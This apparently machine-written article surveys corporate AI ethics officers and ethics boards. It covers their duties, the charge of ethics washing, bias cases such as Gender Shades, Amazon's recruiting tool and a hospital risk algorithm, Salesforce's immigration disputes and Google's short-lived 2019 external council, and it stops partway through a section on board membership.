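# AI ethics officers and AI ethics boards in companies: what they are expected to do and where they have failed

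## What AI ethics officers and ethics boards are supposed to do

An AI ethics officer is a senior employee responsible for putting a company's principles on artificial intelligence into practice. An AI ethics board is a group with a similar purpose. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines it as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". Since about 2018, a number of companies that build or sell AI have created one or both. Officers and boards try to find out whether a product could treat people unfairly, invade their privacy or endanger them. If it could, they press the company to change it or hold it back. Their power to do more than that varies greatly between companies.

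### Officers, teams, committees and boards

Companies use different titles for the AI ethics officer's job. In *Why you should hire a chief AI ethics officer* (World Economic Forum, 2021), Minevich and Rossi found it under the names Head of Responsible AI, AI Ethics Global Leader, Global AI Ethicist and Chief Responsible AI Officer. In a large company, the officer usually depends on a responsible AI team, whose staff test models, review projects and advise engineers day to day. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of people who do this work in industry, describes their mandate and their power over decisions as precarious.

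Companies use the phrase "ethics board" for two different bodies. An internal committee consists of the company's own managers and specialists, most of whom also have another job at the company. An external board consists wholly or mostly of outsiders, such as academics, lawyers and campaigners. Both are separate from the board of directors, which legally governs the company and can replace its chief executive. Ethics boards mostly give advice. According to *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025), they typically draw up principles, review projects, recommend changes and look into complaints.

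The German software company SAP has an AI Ethics Office, a steering committee of senior managers, and an external panel of independent experts from universities and industry. SAP says the office runs an impact assessment of every proposed use of AI and sorts the proposals by risk; the riskier ones go through several reviews before a decision. SAP convenes the panel twice a year to discuss current problems with the steering committee.

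### Two jobs that resemble the ethics officer's

The chief AI officer has a similar title to the AI ethics officer but, in most companies, nearly the opposite task. According to IBM's *Chief AI Officers cut through complexity to create new paths to value*, companies create the post to lead on AI and speed up business results from it. In IBM's (2026) survey of 2,000 chief executives, 76% said that their organisation had a chief AI officer, up from 26% a year before. These figures do not measure how many companies employ someone to slow a product down.

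In *AI Officer and DPO* (2026), written for EFDPO, a European federation of data protection officers, Vladan Rámiš and František Nonnemann separate the "AI evangelist", who drives adoption, from the governance officer, who checks that the company uses AI lawfully and ethically. They think one person should not hold both roles, because combining them creates a conflict of interest in which one side will lose. The US government has combined them. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers who would promote innovation and adoption as well as governance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the policy calls these officers "change agents". They also oversee the safeguards on high-impact AI and may waive them, but only after a written risk assessment. Agencies must normally publish a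 summary of each waiver, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

The data protection officer is a closer comparison, and holds a stronger position than the AI ethics officer. Under the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), one must be appointed by every public authority other than a court, and by organisations whose core business involves monitoring people on a large scale or processing large amounts of sensitive data. The employer must involve the officer in good time in every data protection matter, may not instruct the officer how to do the job, and may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The EU's own institutions must also get the consent of the European Data Protection Supervisor before removing a data protection officer before the end of a term,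 and EDPS (2026) set out a binding procedure for requesting it.

An AI ethics officer has no legal right to any of this. The EU's AI Act does not expressly regulate the post, as EFDPO points out, so a company that wants the officer to have similar independence must grant it "without statutory backing" and can later withdraw it.

The data protection officer is an imperfect model for an AI ethics officer, however. A data protection officer advises and monitors but does not decide how the company uses data, because someone who had made that decision could hardly review it with an open mind. Data protection is also a narrower subject than AI ethics, since a program could store every applicant's file securely and still rank the older applicants last.

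### The officer's job description

Minevich, a strategy adviser, and Rossi, who led AI ethics at IBM, wrote the most quoted case for the role. They wrote as advocates, and the views are theirs, not the Forum's. They say the officer's main goal is to make ethical principles part of a company's operations. An engineer can't act on a principle such as "our AI is fair", so the officer has to turn it into a procedure, with a bias test that every model must pass, a tool that runs the test, and a rule for handling models that fail.

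Minevich and Rossi also wanted the officer to warn chief executives and directors about the unintended risks of AI, and to create a framework that sets out who is accountable for them. The officer should also prepare the company for current and upcoming regulation, and make sure developers are trained to build systems that are fair, robust and explainable. They cited a survey by the credit-scoring company FICO in which 65% of companies could not explain how their AI had reached particular decisions.

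The officer also speaks publicly for the company's approach, works with governments on standards, and shows colleagues that ethics can be a selling point as well as a set of restrictions. This last duty can conflict with the others, because an officer who has told customers that the company's AI is trustworthy has a reason to hope that the next test finds no problems.

Despite these duties, the officer Minevich and Rossi describe has little personal power. They did not propose giving the officer a veto over products or protection against dismissal. They placed the authority in an internal ethics board, led by the officer and with members from every division. The board would have "decision-making power" and the full support of the chief executive, on which the whole arrangement depends.

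A company can also give an officer the power to approve decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of how AI developers say they will manage severe risks, singles out Anthropic for its Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions". The post deals with catastrophic risk, not ethics in general. The reviewers scored Anthropic at 75% for this role. They gave it 10% for having a committee to advise management on risk, because it asked for feedback but had no standing committee. They also could not tell whether the officer makes the decisions or independently checks them, a problem that the data protection rules try to avoid.

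### Five questions to ask of a board

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier wanted to know how the design of a board affects its ability to reduce the risks of AI, especially large-scale harm to people's lives and safety. They broke the design into five questions:

1. Responsibilities: what is the board for, and what may it do?
2. Legal structure: does it belong to the company or stand outside it?
3. Membership: who sits on it, who picks them and who can remove them?
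4. Decision-making: how does it reach decisions, and must the company follow them?
5. Resources: where do its money and its information come from?

The questions apply to each of the cases that follow, and with small changes they apply to officers too.

Schuett and colleagues proposed six possible responsibilities for an ethics board and described the weaknesses of each. An ethics board could advise the company's directors on, for example, research priorities, military partnerships, or how quickly to turn a model into a product. Directors often work part-time and rely on management for information, so they could use an independent adviser. But if they care mainly about profit, the ethics board usually can't make them act on its advice. It could also oversee the release of models and the publication of research. Release is the decisive moment because until then the company can still keep a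 dangerous system to itself.

Supporting risk assessments is more hands-on. Members might point out hazards that the staff have missed, try to get around a safety filter, or commission an outside audit. But other teams may check less carefully if they believe the board will catch their mistakes. Alternatively, a board could review the company's risk management as a whole and assess whether the procedures work in practice. This review adds little if the company already has a good internal audit department, and a part-time board may lack the time and expertise to do it.

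The fifth responsibility is to interpret the company's principles, either in general or in a particular case, which helps only if people in the company take the principles seriously. The sixth is to serve as a contact point for whistle-blowers. For example, an engineer who has found a serious flaw in a product could go to the board in confidence if their manager wants to release it anyway. Schuett and colleagues thought this was promising but easy to get wrong. Employees have to know about the arrangement and trust it, and at least one board member must have experience with whistle-blowing cases.

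The choice between an internal committee and an external board is largely a choice between knowledge and independence. Members of an internal committee know the company and hear about its work informally, but senior management can dissolve the committee at any time, and members who argue against a profitable product are arguing against their own bosses. An external board is freer to object but knows less about what is happening inside the company.

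A poor choice of first members can make a board fail before it begins work. Schuett and colleagues expected most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. They wanted members to be removable only by a special majority and for a special reason, and never because of what they had decided.

A board's decision-making rules cover its quorum, who can call a meeting and, more important, whether its decisions are advisory or binding. A board that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency. The company may reject an advisory board's recommendations, but it must follow binding decisions. A contract can give an external board binding power, though the board still cannot physically prevent a release. If the company ignores the board, the worst legal consequence is a claim for breach of contract. Legally binding decisions are very difficult or impossible to arrange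 for an internal committee. Management may promise to respect the committee's veto, but nobody can enforce that promise in court. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of one ethics board with binding power, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on whether posts stay up on Facebook and Instagram.

A company that pays a board year by year can use the money as leverage. Information is harder for the board to secure than money. The company might withhold a document, send it late, or bury the important page in a long report. Any of these can mislead the board, even if the company is acting in good faith.

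### An invented example: a program that screens job applicants

Suppose a software company wants to sell a program that reads job applications, scores each one and passes the best to a human recruiter. The company has an AI ethics officer with a small responsible AI team. The officer chairs an internal committee that includes the heads of product, law, personnel and sales. The committee can hold up a project, but the chief executive can overrule it. An external board of eight people meets twice a year to advise the company. The *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz and Welsch, 2023) divides the life of an AI product into ideation, validation, realization, productization and operations, and this section uses the same stages.

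At the idea stage there is only a two-page proposal. The officer can find out that the program is meant to save recruiters' time, and can ask whether it needs to rank people at all, since it might be enough to pick out applications with missing documents. The committee can class the project as high-risk, or end it at almost no cost by refusing it a budget. The external board will hear of the proposal only if the officer puts it on the agenda. The board can then recommend that the company not rank people, but the company doesn't have to follow the recommendation.

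During validation, the company checks whether the idea can work, and the officer now sees the data. The program will learn from ten years of hiring decisions by the company's clients, and eight in ten of the engineers they hired were men. It would therefore learn to predict whom managers used to choose rather than who did the job well. An impact assessment should reveal this problem. The one Vought requires of federal agencies covers a system's purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects on civil rights. The officer can then recommend different data.

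The committee meanwhile has to define "fair", and it decides that among equally qualified applicants, the program must shortlist women at no less than nine-tenths of the rate for men. There is no neutral way to pick such a threshold. The external board may be most useful here, since AI companies are often remote from the people their systems affect. A member who works with disabled job-seekers might point out, as none of the engineers had, that the program marks people down for gaps in employment and that many of those gaps are due to illness.

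During realization, the engineers build the program and the responsible AI team tests it on 1,000 invented applications, 500 from men and 500 from women, with matching qualifications. The program shortlists 60 of the men (12%) and 42 of the women (8.4%). The women's rate is seven-tenths of the men's, so the program fails the test. The engineers delete the applicant's sex from the data and run the test again. This time the program shortlists 48 women and the ratio rises to eight-tenths, which still fails, because other details, such as a women's college or a period of part-time work, carry much of the same information. The officer knows all this within a day and can recommend retraining. The committee can refuse to let the project move on. The external board knows only what the company chooses to send, perhaps just that the results have improved. If it had its own budget, it could commission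 an audit and see both ratios.

The next stage is productization, when the company prepares the program for sale. The sales team has promised it to a large client for October 1. The external board next meets in November, so unless it can call a special meeting, it will give its opinion on a product that is already in use. The officer recommends a six-week delay. The committee votes for the delay, the head of sales appeals to the chief executive, and the chief executive decides. An ordinary advisory board can object, and its members can resign. If the board had a contract that made its approval a condition of release, the company would need to persuade it or risk a claim for breach. *SCOR* (2025), a proposed framework for responsible innovation, includes an imaginary case in which an oversight board reviews an AI hiring tool and may veto it.

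Suppose the chief executive sides with sales and the company releases the program. In the operations stage, the officer can monitor results from real clients and recommend withdrawing the program, but that would now mean breaking contracts and making an embarrassing announcement. The committee can still order a suspension, subject to the same appeal. The external board may learn something new if an engineer who believes someone made the test results look better than they were can write to one of its members.

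### The charge of ethics washing

A company could go through that whole process, release the program anyway, and still publicize its external board. Critics call this ethics washing, meaning that a company uses the appearance of ethical oversight to improve its image or keep regulators away without changing its conduct. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) is an early source for the charge. One of its examples, retold in DataEthics.eu's *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation*, concerns a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who spoke on a conference panel in 2018. By Wagner's account, she emphasized how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for the transfer of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. If the account is right, she defended the company when it most needed her criticism.

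The officer's post attracts the same suspicion. Sweidan (2021), in *The Chief AI Ethics Officer: A Champion or a PR Stunt?*, took seriously the possibility that the post is a PR stunt. Her main worry was that if a company handed ethics to one officer as a separate task, everybody else would feel free to ignore it. She still defended the role because she thought a general corporate ethics officer would lose sight of the problems specific to AI. She concluded that the post's success depends on the person the company hires. That seems too generous to the companies, because in the example above even the most gifted officer would have lost to the head of sales.

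Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned that people who are rightly tired of sham ethics boards may go too far and dismiss moral argument itself as a trick, along with the corporate bodies that misuse it.

A more practical reply to the charge is that a body without a veto can still have considerable influence. It can inform directors, who cannot later claim ignorance if they have read that the program shortlists women at 80% of the rate for men. It can delay a decision, because an unfinished review gives cautious managers a reason to wait. It can also publicise its concerns. Schuett and colleagues noted that a board with no legal power can publish its decisions, its members can resign in protest, and employees or shareholders may take up the cause.

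The reply holds only if the company has left these routes open. A board cannot inform anyone about tests it has not seen, or delay a product it first hears of at the launch. Whether members can go public depends on what they signed when they joined. If the eight outsiders accepted a strict confidentiality agreement, they can resign over the hiring program but may not be free to say why.

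## How bias scandals created demand for the roles, and how far they have spread

Advocates of AI ethics officers and boards often point to three cases of biased software that became public in 2018 and 2019. The cases involved programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, a recruiting tool at Amazon, and an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. A reviewer could have caught each fault early, but each would have required a check at a different stage of the work and a different kind of knowledge.

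### Face analysis

In the spring of 2017, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Gebru was at Microsoft Research when their paper, *Gender Shades* (2018), appeared, and she later helped lead Google's Ethical AI team.

Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one existing collection of test photographs and 86% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker".

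Overall, the programs were right about 88% to 94% of the time, which might have seemed good enough to sell. The errors looked very different once the researchers had split them by sex and skin type:

| Program | All faces | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% |
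| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the sample and well over half of each program's mistakes.

Worse photographs from some of the African parliaments could have explained the results, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were good and the members had a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and all of the Microsoft program's errors there were on darker-skinned women. They could not establish the cause. Skin colour may go together with face shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the companies' training data. They tested only the labelling of sex, not the face recognition that police forces use to look for suspects.

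An ethics reviewer could have caught this fault before release. The test needed only a balanced set of photographs and a decision to report the results by group. IBM could also have noticed a hint in the confidence scores its product returned with each label, which were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but fell to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. It is unclear whether anyone at the three companies had the job of checking for such faults. Their documentation gave no accuracy figures on the standard tests and did not describe the training data, so customers could not have known what had been checked or by whom.

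### Amazon's recruiting tool

The Amazon case closely resembles the invented hiring program in the previous section. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that a team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, began work in 2014 on software to score job applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them on résumés that applicants, most of them men, had sent to Amazon over ten years.

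By 2015 Amazon knew that its recruiting software did not score candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon corrected for those terms, but nobody could be sure that the models would not find other terms that had the same effect. They already favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. Amazon had disbanded the team behind the software by early 2017.

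There is less evidence about Amazon's recruiting tool than about the face-analysis programs. Dastin, a Reuters reporter, relied on five anonymous sources and had no error rates. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. His sources said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations, which Amazon did not dispute, but had not relied on them alone. Amazon gave up on the tool because of its bias and also because it recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and its results were almost random.

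An ethics reviewer could have raised the problem in 2014, before anyone had written much code, by asking whose résumés the models would learn from. Dastin mentions no such reviewer, but Amazon's own machine-learning specialists found the fault about a year into the project. The case is therefore a better argument for requiring somebody to disclose such faults publicly than for appointing an ethics officer. The public learned of the fault three years after the company did, and a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told Dastin that job candidates might never know that an employer had used such a tool on them.

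### The health-care algorithm

The hardest fault to spot was in software that hospitals use to find patients who need extra help, such as a dedicated nurse or more appointments. The software gives each patient a risk score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its use at one hospital, where patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically and doctors decided for the others above the 55th percentile. The study used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

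The researchers compared patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were sicker. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. They then simulated a fairer system by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

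The software's designers had trained it to predict, without using race, how much each patient would cost in the following year. They assumed that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. The likely reasons included poverty, difficulty getting to a clinic, and distrust of doctors. A program that predicted cost accurately would therefore rank a sick Black patient too low.

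This is why the product would have passed an ordinary fairness test. A reviewer who compared predicted with actual costs would have found that the figures for the two groups matched closely. The doctors who had the final say on enrolment did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% that would have resulted from following the scores alone.

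The time to catch the fault was when the designers chose what to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data and found that 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black when the model predicted total cost, compared with 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. An ethics reviewer would have had to ask whether cost was a fair stand-in for illness, and would have needed to know something about American medicine to doubt it. The whole industry predicted cost, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to judge the accuracy of the ten most widely used programs.

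The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and got the same result, so it already had the data to find the fault, whether or not it employed anyone to look for it. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried having the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84% on one measure. The paper does not name the manufacturer, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Optum. New York regulators wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group about Optum's algorithm, according to a news report listed in the AI Incident Database.

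### The first appointments, 2018 to 2021

There is some evidence that reports of these faults led companies to hire people to prevent more of them. In April 2019, O'Brien and Lerman wrote in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that the new committees and job titles were meant to address concerns about racial and gender bias in face recognition and other AI. But they also listed fears about job losses and about police and military use, and the account of the companies' motives was their own.

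The best documented appointment had a different origin, an employee protest at Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers. In March 2018 the company took on US Customs and Border Protection as a client, under contracts for personnel software and tools for managing border activities. In June, while the government was separating immigrant children from their parents at the border, more than 650 employees signed a petition against the work (Meyer, 2018, *Salesforce Employees Petition CEO Marc Benioff Over Contracts With Border Authorities*). Marc Benioff, the chief executive, refused to cancel the contracts, and the company pledged $1 million to help the families (Fortune, 2018).

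That same year Benioff announced an Office of Ethical and Humane Use. Salesforce hired Paula Goldman from the investment firm Omidyar Network to run it as Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer, starting on January 7, 2019. She reported to the Chief Equality Officer, which put her at least two levels below Benioff.

There are two accounts of why the office exists. *Pioneering technology, responsibly*, by Principia Advisory, a consultancy that helped Salesforce draft its ethical principles, begins with employees' questions about the border contract. The trade publication MediaPost also expected Goldman to deal with the contract. Salesforce's own history of the office (2020) does not mention the contract and refers instead to biased algorithms, such as speech recognition that struggled to understand women and a lending program that took account of race and neighbourhood. Both concerns may have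 played a part, but the consultancy's account is more convincing because it fits the order of events and a consultancy has little reason to bring up a client's embarrassment unless it mattered.

The difference affects what the officer is expected to do. A bias test can show that a program treats women worse than men, but it cannot settle whether to sell a working program to the border police. The early work of Goldman's office mostly concerned the second kind of question. After consulting a council of employees, academics and other outsiders, the office helped produce two rules, neither of which affected the border contract: Salesforce's chatbots must not be passed off as human, and shops using its software may not sell assault weapons to private individuals.

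The other early bodies are linked to bias scandals mostly by timing. Microsoft and IBM set up internal committees at around the time their products did badly in *Gender Shades*, but the dates alone do not prove that the audit was the reason. Google named an outside council in March 2019, after employee protests had led it to drop a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video. For Amazon, O'Brien and Lerman listed funding for federal research on fairness but no ethics post. The health-care study appeared in October 2019, too late to explain any of these. It could at most have strengthened later arguments for such appointments, including Minevich and Rossi's general call for chief AI ethics officers in 2021.

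### How common the roles are

That call had little effect outside the technology industry. Four years later, Computer Weekly's *The rise (or not) of AI ethics officers* reported that the role had not taken off outside large technology vendors, even though 79% of executives said AI ethics was important to their company's approach. Ryan Mangan, the founder of a software firm, called the dedicated officer a "unicorn". Isabella Grandi of the IT company NTT Data said most organisations add the work to someone's existing job, often in data governance or legal, and give that person limited influence.

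Surveys show a great deal of activity under the name "AI governance". For the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), the privacy professionals' association IAPP surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in the spring of 2024. Of these, 77% said their organisation was currently working on AI governance, and the share was close to 90% among organisations already using AI. But a company can be "working on" governance without employing anyone to do it. IAPP's case studies suggest that companies often have a written policy and no dedicated staff until AI becomes central to their plans. In the survey, 35% of respondents complained that the people responsible for AI governance had no voice at senior level.

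IAPP also reported that half of AI governance professionals sit in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. Because the figure combines the four, it gives no idea how many work on ethics. Other surveys suggest that privacy is the largest part:

- In newer IAPP research, which AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* reported in 2026, 67% said that the privacy function had the primary responsibility for AI governance.
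- In a survey for Dastra, a data-protection software company, 51% of organisations regarded AI compliance as the data protection officer's job, Computer Weekly reported.
- In an undated survey from Ohio State University's Moritz College of Law, 60% of respondents said their organisation had made particular people responsible for managing AI responsibly. Companies most often chose people with expertise in privacy (59.5%), under titles from privacy manager to responsible AI officer.

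The first of these figures is probably too high for companies in general. Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, told AdExchanger that her organisation surveys privacy professionals, "which introduces a little bias". People tend to hear about the work that reaches their own department. The surveys still show the same pattern, but none of these figures is a count of AI ethics officers. Chief AI officers are far more common, and three-quarters of the chief executives in IBM's 2026 survey said they had one.

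### From "ethics" to "governance"

Companies have also grown wary of the word "ethics". Brandon Purcell, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Computer Weekly that the word suggests a particular morality, which is awkward for a multinational with staff and customers in many cultures, and even within one divided country. Firms therefore advertise jobs in "responsible AI" or, more often, "AI governance".

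The new name can bring a change of purpose. In the foreword to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, Joe Jones of IAPP and Evi Fuelle of Credo AI, which sells governance software, describe the work as giving businesses certainty and removing barriers to their use of AI. Someone hired on those terms may still block a harmful product, but they will find it harder to argue that the company should not build a lawful product at all, the kind of argument Salesforce's employees were making in 2018.

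Jérôme de Mercey, a co-founder of Dastra, thinks data protection officers are well suited to the job, because data protection and AI ethics are both mainly about defining a purpose and managing the risk. He has an interest in saying so, but the health-care case supports him. Someone who insisted on a precise purpose might have noticed that the hospitals wanted to find sick patients, while the software picked out expensive ones. Purcell doubts that data protection officers know enough about AI to ask how a developer trained and evaluated a model, especially when the training data came from outside the company. He also doubts that an ordinary data scientist would think to compare acceptance rates between groups of applicants, although Amazon's specialists evidently noticed something similar.

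Purcell's objection seems right for the three programs tested in *Gender Shades*. They could have complied with every rule on storing photographs and still had error rates of 21% to 35% for darker-skinned women. A privacy officer could learn to ask for results by group, but the job description would have to require it and the company would have to allow time for it.

Whoever does the work also needs a way to stop a product. Purcell wants a responsible AI lead to be at least a vice-president, to join a project when someone first proposes it, and to have a say in whether it goes ahead. Gopinath Polavarapu, an executive at the software company Jaggaer, wants the person to report to the chief executive, the risk committee or the board of directors, with the power to pause a model. Frank Buytendijk of the research firm Gartner prefers an advisory board, because managers may hide their dilemmas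 from a body that can take over their projects. He says the advisory boards he has spoken to report that companies essentially never ignore their recommendations. But these boards were describing their own influence, and a board that expects a refusal may not make the recommendation.

### A second dispute at Salesforce

Salesforce has had a senior officer with "ethical" in her title since 2019, and has faced another dispute about immigration enforcement since then. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that its CEO, Marc Benioff, had communicated with federal officials about using AI to speed up hiring for mass deportations. Salesforce did not dispute that the documents were authentic but said it could not comment on them, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE*.

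In February 2026, Salesforce employees circulated a letter asking CEO Marc Benioff to bar immigration agents from using the company's software. They criticised a reported pitch to help US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) hire 10,000 agents and go through tips from the public (Sen, 2026, *Salesforce Employees Demand CEO Marc Benioff Cut Ties With ICE*). TechTarget reported their argument that Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents, could automate the handling of tips in a way that would break the company's own policy on ethical use. The employees were objecting to an offer and to what the software might do, so the case is not comparable with the measured fault in the hospital algorithm.

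Goldman still held her post that month, and Salesforce also listed her as an executive vice-president of product, a higher rank than the one she had joined with. Working in the product division should let her hear about new software early, but it also gives her a stake in the products her office judges. This is close to the conflict of interest that EFDPO warned about.

If the reports of the pitch are accurate, either Goldman's office reviewed it and did not stop it, or the company left its ethics officer out of one of its most contentious sales. If her office did review it, she may have had good reasons to let it go ahead, or she may have argued against it and lost. The employees addressed their letter to Benioff, as they had in 2018, although the company now had an ethics office with a confidential hotline.

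## Google's external council of 2019 and the argument for mixed expertise

An ethics officer such as Paula Goldman at Salesforce may have to judge both a biased model and a contract with the border police. Few people have the training for both, so many advocates of ethics boards want companies to put such questions to a group with mixed expertise. Google tried this in March 2019 with an outside council of eight people, but closed it nine days later, before its first meeting.

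### The argument for a mixed board

The argument has four steps:

1. The harm an AI system can do is technical, legal and social at once.
2. No single person knows enough about all of these fields.
3. The people whom a system affects know things about it that specialists miss.
4. A company should therefore leave the judgement to a mixed body of specialists and affected people.

The hospital algorithm shows how different kinds of harm are connected. The technical choice to predict cost turned a social inequality into lower scores for Black patients, and New York regulators then made the problem a legal one.

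Deloitte's *Does your company need a Chief AI Ethics Officer* argues against relying on one ethicist. Developers and business managers often want something different from what ethics requires, so an ethicist regularly has to contradict them, and they can easily dismiss someone who doesn't know their field. The ethicist would therefore need credibility in technology, regulation, business, psychology and philosophy, and Deloitte considers such a person practically impossible to find. Even a company that found one would soon need more, much as companies that once hired all-round data scientists now employ teams of specialists. Deloitte is a consultancy that sells outside expertise, but its point about credibility still holds. Deloitte also wants a senior executive to lead the work, because an ethicist alone would lack the authority.

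The claim about affected people rests on a different kind of knowledge. *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, published in MIT Technology Review, collected advice to the company from outside specialists. One of them, Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, called affected people experts on their own lived experience and wanted Google to pay communities to review its products during development. They would notice a fault like the penalty for employment gaps in the invented hiring program, but no patient could have discovered the fault in the hospital algorithm from their own treatment.

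The last step of the argument is the weakest, because even if nobody knows enough alone, an officer could ask an engineer, a lawyer and a patients' group in turn and then decide. A standing body has two advantages: its members can challenge one another, and the officer can't quietly leave out the adviser most likely to object. It also has a drawback, since when eight people share a judgement, each can blame the other seven for it. At most, the argument shows whom a company ought to consult, and it gives no reason why the company would have to listen to them.

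### March 26 to April 4, 2019

Google published a set of AI principles in June 2018, after 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, its drone-video contract with the Pentagon. On March 26, 2019, Kent Walker, the company's head of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, or ATEAC. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, said the council would consider some of the hardest questions that arose under the principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Members would serve for the rest of the year and meet four times, starting in April. Google planned to publish a report summarising their discussions.

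Google (2019) also issued longer biographies of the eight members:

| Member | Post in 2019 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Professor, Carnegie Mellon University | Economics of privacy |
| Bubacarr Bah | Researcher, African Institute for Mathematical Sciences | Applied mathematics, data science |
| Joanna Bryson | Associate professor, University of Bath | Psychology and AI |
| William J. Burns | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Diplomacy |
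| De Kai | Professor, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Machine translation |
| Luciano Floridi | Professor, University of Oxford | Philosophy, digital ethics |
| Dyan Gibbens | Chief executive, Trumbull | Engineering, drones |
| Kay Coles James | President, Heritage Foundation | Public policy |

The list covered a wide range of fields, but the biographies mention no lawyer and nobody from a civil rights organisation.

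On March 30, Acquisti said on Twitter that he was declining the invitation. He said he was devoted to research on fairness and related questions but did not think the council was "the right forum" for him. He did not say whether James's appointment had influenced him.

On Monday, April 1, a group of employees calling themselves Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter demanding that Google remove James. Her organisation, a conservative think tank, had opposed gay and transgender rights. She had criticised the Equality Act, a bill banning discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation or gender identity, and had written that it would open women's bathrooms and sports teams to "biological males". The signatories also called her anti-immigrant. In the letter, which Gizmodo reprinted in full, they argued that the harms of AI fall mainly on people who already face discrimination,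 and that by appointing James, Google endorsed her views as a valid contribution to its decisions.

Support for the letter grew quickly. Business Insider reported more than 500 employee signatures, and the organisers counted over 900 by midday on Monday, according to CNN's *Google employees demand removal of conservative member from AI-ethics council* (2019). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) gives a total of 2,476. More than 300 outside experts and campaigners, including Buolamwini, also signed. One organiser, an engineer who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, told CNN that they used to feel Google supported its transgender employees but were now "very disappointed".

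The second objection was to Gibbens, who had managed engineering and logistics for the Air Force's Global Hawk drone and whose company worked on automation for the energy and defence industries. Inquirer's *Google Breaks up Artificial Intelligence Ethics Board* (2019) reported that her appointment revived the argument about military uses of AI. The timing was poor because the Maven contract ended that month.

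Google closed the council on April 4, saying that ATEAC "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions. Google thus avoided choosing between James and the employees who objected to her, but it also gave up the advice of the six other remaining members.

Reactions were divided. Common Dreams (2019) reported that Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, praised the people who had campaigned against what she called ethics-washing "that makes room for bigotry". In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) accused the company of giving in to a "rage mob".

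Bryson had stayed on the council and regretted its end. Bryson (2019) wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that Google had drafted a policy on face recognition and planned to spend a full day of the first meeting having the council "stress test" it. Google expected four days of work from her at most, including that day. The people she spoke to at Google seemed profoundly disturbed by what face recognition could do. She believed that everybody would be less safe without the council, especially the disadvantaged groups its critics had claimed to defend. Her account is good evidence that some people at Google wanted serious advice. The council never discussed the policy, so it is impossible to check whether its advice would have made anyone safer.

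### Expertise, representation and political balance

A company may appoint someone to a board for their expertise, because they belong to a group its products affect, or because they hold political views the board would otherwise lack. Much of the dispute over James came from treating these reasons as the same.

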